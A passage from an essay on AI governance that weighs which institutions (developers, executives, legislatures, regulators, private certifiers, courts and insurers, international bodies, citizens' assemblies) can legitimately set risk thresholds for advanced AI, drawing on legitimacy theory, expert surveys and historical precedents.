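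The political scientist Robert Dahl, who gave the principle its modern wording, thought it was the best general rule of inclusion anyone was likely to find. He also saw that it could extend participation in elections beyond a country's borders. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that his own people should take part in American elections because they had to live with the results. Fung and Gray count other ways of having a say besides voting, such as a right to speak at a hearing or a duty on decision makers to review how their choices affect outsiders.

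Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, doubts that the principle tells us who should decide. She takes an example from Nozick, in which a rejected suitor is deeply affected by someone's choice of spouse but has no right to vote on it. She thinks other people's interests more often affect how a decision should be made than who should make it, so the decision maker should consider those interests but still make the decision.

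She is right about marriage, but her objection is weaker for dangerous technology. The suitor loses something he hoped for but had no claim to, while a person living beside a leaking chemical plant may lose his health, which was already his. If Hansson is right that everyone has at least a provisional right not to be put at risk, people in danger are owed more than consideration. The first test of legitimacy is therefore whether the people exposed to a risk have a say.

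The other four tests draw mainly on *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006). The paper is about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, so applying its standard to companies and national regulators goes beyond its original scope. By that standard, an institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states, avoid serious injustice, provide benefits that nobody else could, and keep to its own stated goals and procedures. It should also give outsiders the information they need to judge it and to challenge its goals.

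In their account, accountability requires a standard, information about whether the decision maker met it, and the power to penalise the decision maker if not. That power suggests a test of removability, meaning whether anyone acting for the people at risk can replace the decision maker or overturn the decision. Their demand that a body provide benefits suggests a test of competence, and their demand that it keep to its stated goals suggests a test of independence from the contest, because an organisation that gains from taking a risk is badly placed to enforce a limit on it. The fifth test, reach across borders, comes from their observation that democracies tend to disregard foreigners.

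Buchanan and Keohane hold that the more of their substantive criteria an institution meets, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. The five tests work the same way. In a rough scoring, no institution does well on all five.

| Institution | Voice for those exposed | Removability | Competence | Independence from the contest | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Low | Low | High | Low | Medium |
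| Executives and armed forces | Low | Medium | High on security | Low | Low |
| Legislatures | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Expert regulators | Medium | Medium | High if well funded | High if they need not promote the industry | Low |
| Courts and insurers | Medium, mostly after harm | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| International bodies | Medium | Low | Medium | Low where rivals hold a veto | High |
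| Citizens' assemblies | High | Low | Medium, after briefing | High | Low so far |

### Developers

Developers know more about their models than anyone else, and they can stop a training run at once. Scientists have restrained themselves before. In July 1974, a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. Researchers largely complied until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. But most of those biologists depended on public grants, and the American agency that paid for much of the work soon issued its own rules, whereas AI developers have investors and are competing commercially.

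MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers in rounds and can revise its answers after seeing the group's. The panel judged that developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, are most responsible for dealing with AI risks, but that users and the general public are most vulnerable to them.

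The study defined responsibility as a combination of an obligation to act, the skill to do so and a part in causing the harm. These may make a developer responsible for preventing harm, but none of them gives it the right to decide how much danger other people should face.

The experts also thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took extra precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. These figures should be read cautiously, because people who judge risks one at a time can easily imply a total they would reject. If the 18 risks were independent, for example, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%, but the categories overlap, so the experts need not believe that. MIT points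 out that the public is also the most vulnerable group when planes crash or medicines have side effects. In those industries, mandatory standards, enforcement and liability give the responsible companies a reason to protect the public.

Experts on AI policy mostly don't want companies to set the limits alone. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 of them in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

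| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Only AI companies should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| Only AI companies should set them now, but governments should eventually | −1.03 |
| Only governments should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |

The first statement scored lowest of all 98. The second is close to the companies' defence that somebody had to act until governments were ready, and the experts disliked it almost as much. They generally wanted several groups to set thresholds together. About 61% of those who gave a location were in the United States, Britain or France, so the survey is weak evidence of opinion in countries outside the race.

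*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (2025) compares AI with food and medicines, where the law doesn't let manufacturers be the only judges of safety. Newman, Raman and colleagues want governments, academics and civil society to help choose the limits as well as check them. They don't count industry bodies as independent if the leading developers provide nearly all their funding. They have some stake in this as academics who recommend thresholds themselves, but the comparison with medicines is sound.

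### Executives and armed forces

A president has access to secret intelligence, can act quickly and, in a democracy, has to answer to voters. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. A treaty banning them followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its own programme, but the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. An executive can therefore set a limit during an arms race, most easily on a weapon the country can do without, but few people in Washington now think the country can do without AI.

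The main objection to letting executives and armed forces set the limits is that they are in the race, and many of the people they put at risk are foreigners. They also control the evidence. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car, so the buyer can reasonably assume that something is wrong. By the same reasoning, the Pentagon's long delay in publishing its findings on the Minab school strike weakens its claim to set its own limits on civilian deaths. Armed forces have good reasons to keep future targets secret, but those reasons rarely justify hiding the casualty cut-off used in a past campaign.

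### Legislatures

A legislature can bind every developer in a country, and voters can remove its members. It is also a good place to make value judgements, such as how to weigh faster cures against a small chance of disaster.

In 1990, the British Parliament barred scientists from keeping a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. A regulator licenses research within that limit, which a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock had proposed in 1984. There was some biological reason to draw the line about there, because the embryo's main axis starts to form at that stage, but no biological evidence could show that research was acceptable on day 14 and wrong on day 15. Parliament needed a clear number that people with different moral views could accept. A risk threshold for AI would be a similar compromise, though an inspector would find it much harder to estimate the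 probability of a catastrophe than to count days.

Parliament took six years to act on Warnock's proposal, and AI developers release several generations of models in that time. Legislators also hear more from companies than from people who might be harmed. A more serious problem is that Congress answers only to American voters, so it could pass an excellent law for Americans that left people in other countries unprotected.

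### Regulators or competing private certifiers

Koessler and colleagues claim that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds. That claim is most convincing when a legislature has created the regulator, told it whom to protect and kept the power to overrule it. The regulator then has some authority from voters, and it can build expertise that few legislators have.

American drug regulation shows what such a body can do. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more, although the company pressed her to approve the drug. By the end of 1961 doctors had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 children worldwide. Very few of them were American, because the United States had been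 slower than Europe to adopt the drug.

The same example suggests how a regulator can go wrong. The victims of a drug that an official should have refused are easy to see, but people who die waiting for a good one rarely know that earlier approval would have saved them. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore tend to be too cautious. A regulator may also grow too close to the companies it oversees, and its link to voters can be weak. Buchanan and Keohane warn that when officials have a lot of discretion, the public's influence on them can become nominal.

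Public consultation can strengthen that link, and Koessler and colleagues point out that American nuclear regulators have used it. They add that a limit can account for fairness. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter risk limits where they endanger schools, hospitals or prisons. An AI regulator could similarly demand more protection for hospitals whose old computers are easy to attack.

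In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly. He expects an AI capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within a year. He therefore wants the government to set up a process for solving problems instead of specifying the solutions. He compares this to the US Constitution, which sets out how to settle future disputes.

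Under Ball's proposal, the government would authorise several private bodies to oversee developers. Developers could choose to join, and one of these bodies would check that they met a higher standard of care than usual. In return, the law would protect them from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Ball would have them oversee the whole company, because models now change almost every week. The protection would probably not cover an accident like the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI was running the test itself.

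The comparison with the Constitution exposes a weakness in Ball's scheme. State conventions ratified the Constitution, so at least some of the people it bound had agreed to it. Under the scheme, the developer agrees, but the person who might be harmed loses a right to sue without having a choice. Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies. The family could sue only the criminal, who probably can't pay, even though the developer could.

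Competition among certifiers is also risky, because a developer rejected by four certifiers could still find a fifth that accepts it. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but officials would need considerable expertise to recognise a lax certifier. His scheme therefore requires the government to have some of the same expertise that a regulator would need.

| | Public regulator | Private certifiers |
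|---|---|---|
| Main strength | Acts for the public and can bind every developer | Can try several methods and change them quickly |
| What it needs | Skilled staff, access to models, power to stop a release, better risk estimates | A public standard of care, officials who remove weak certifiers, money for victims who can't sue |
| How it could fail | Becomes too slow, too cautious or too close to the industry | Developers choose the least demanding certifier |

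The two proposals conflict less than they seem to, because they could handle different parts of the decision. A legislature or regulator could decide how much risk is acceptable, and private bodies could compete to find the best way to check that developers stay within that limit. Ball is more persuasive about checking than about setting the limit, because checking changes with each new technique, while the public's willingness to accept a risk of mass death probably doesn't.

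### Courts, liability and insurance

Liability can limit a risk without anyone having to agree on how much risk is acceptable. If a company has to pay for the harm it causes, it has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Insurance charges the company for that risk every year. Suppose an insurer thinks a developer's models have a 1 in 200 chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss. The expected loss is $50 million a year, so the premium must be at least that. Monitoring that halved the risk could lower the premium by $25 million a year, so the developer would save money if the monitoring cost less than that.

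Insurance has worked as a limit on a dangerous technology before. Steam boilers often exploded in the nineteenth century. In 1866 a company in Hartford, Connecticut, began to insure them, and owners who wanted insurance had to satisfy its inspectors. An insurer loses money when a boiler it covers explodes, so it has little reason to overlook danger to keep its customer ahead of a rival. Courts are independent too, and they let a single injured person demand an answer from a very large company.

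But courts usually act after the harm, and a victim has to show who caused it, which xAI's neighbours in Southaven may be unable to do. Insurers also need data on past accidents to set premiums, and AI has caused few large accidents.

The biggest gap in liability is for the largest disasters. If a disaster killed 1.5 million people and a court valued each life at $13 million, the damages would be about $20 trillion. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay at most 5% of that, far less than the half that would make the developer in the earlier example hesitate. Congress faced a similar problem in 1957, when private insurers would not fully cover nuclear accidents, and it capped the industry's liability so that companies would build reactors. Compulsory insurance could work well for AI disasters costing a few billion dollars, but larger ones need a limit that applies before launch.

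### International bodies

Among existing institutions, only international ones can claim to represent most people outside the countries leading the race. The 2026 UN talks on autonomous weapons show that this representation may achieve little.

On 21 November 2026 a conference in Geneva ended without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, and that major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the proposal. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers these weapons. The conference instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft a text, and put off deciding whether the text will be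 binding.

The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this agreement a "significant step forward". ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. The ICRC's judgement seems more accurate, because states had already been discussing the subject for more than ten years and could still end up with a text that binds nobody. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also describes the agreement as watered down.

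People outside the race took part in the talks through their governments. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for such a protocol, counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. If all 98 belong to the convention, they make up more than three-quarters of its members.

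Consensus gives all 128 states the same veto, but when no rule exists, a veto helps only the states that want none. If Panama blocks a weak treaty, the weapons remain unregulated, which is what opponents of any treaty wanted anyway. Consensus therefore gives the most power to the states already building the weapons.

People under undemocratic governments are represented even less well. Buchanan and Keohane argue that an illegitimate state's consent cannot make an international body legitimate. They rely partly on independent groups that gather information, check official claims and publicise the interests of people governments ignore. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots did some of this work in Geneva, but neither had a vote.

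States that want a treaty can negotiate one elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. Most countries joined that ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025, several European countries near Russia began to leave it because they feared an attack. Buchanan and Keohane would not consider a treaty illegitimate just because the great powers stayed out. An institution that restrains unjust wars keeps its legitimacy, in their view, even if a state waging one objects, but it may still fail to protect anyone from that state.

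The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, struck a better balance. Its members can tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing countries and the rest. They usually agree without voting, but no single country is guaranteed a veto. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out and helped poorer members pay for the change. Every member of the UN eventually joined.

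A similar voting rule for AI would give countries outside the race real power over the limits. Getting the United States and China to accept it would be much harder than getting agreement on the ozone rule, because industry could replace the ozone-damaging chemicals, whereas neither country sees a substitute for advanced AI.

### Public opinion and citizens' assemblies

Polls suggest that Americans want stricter limits on AI but have little faith in those who might set them. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. But 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

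A Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for such limits, and "proven safe" is an attractive phrase that respondents could endorse without giving anything up. No nuclear plant could meet that standard if it meant zero risk. The poll is good evidence that most Americans want more caution, but a regulator could not derive a risk threshold from it.

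A citizens' assembly gives people time to consider the trade-offs. Members are usually chosen by lot to resemble the population, question experts on different sides, and discuss the issue before making recommendations. They don't need campaign money or an industry job afterwards, and the people most exposed to a risk have the same chance of selection as anyone else.

A local panel judged a new technology in this way shortly after Asilomar, where scientists had agreed on rules for genetic research without consulting the people who lived near their laboratories. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some of the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of local residents to study them. Officials chose the members, so it was not a true lottery. After months of hearings, the panel recommended that the research go ahead with safeguards stricter than the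 federal ones, and the council agreed. The city later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. The panel's decision is some evidence against the fear that a frightened public would ban everything.

AI companies have tried milder versions. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes online, with little real discussion. The resulting rules overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. The same year, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss online how chatbots should behave. The participants read briefing material, talked in small groups and questioned experts.

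Both exercises show that ordinary people can discuss rules for AI, and Meta's shows that they can do it across borders. But neither asked how large a chance of catastrophe the participants would accept, and the company decided what to do with the results. An organiser can also influence an assembly by choosing the question, the briefing and the experts. Voters can't remove the assembly's members, whose role ends when the work is done. For that reason, an assembly is better suited to advising a body that voters can remove than to making binding law alone.

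Experts may resist giving the public even that role. When Schuett and colleagues asked which groups should provide input on thresholds, respondents were least keen on the general public and most keen on academic and research institutions. That preference makes sense for measuring a model's capabilities, but much less sense for deciding what chance of death other people should accept.

An assembly would have the most influence if a legislature had to adopt its answers or publicly explain why not. It could be asked, for example, what yearly chance of a disaster killing a million people would be tolerable in return for cures arriving five years sooner. A regulator would then apply the legislature's decision. For risks that cross borders, the organisers could draw members from many countries, including some with no frontier AI developer, and governments negotiating a treaty could promise to do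 the same as the legislature. That would give a villager in Panama a small chance of a direct say, which no existing institution offers.
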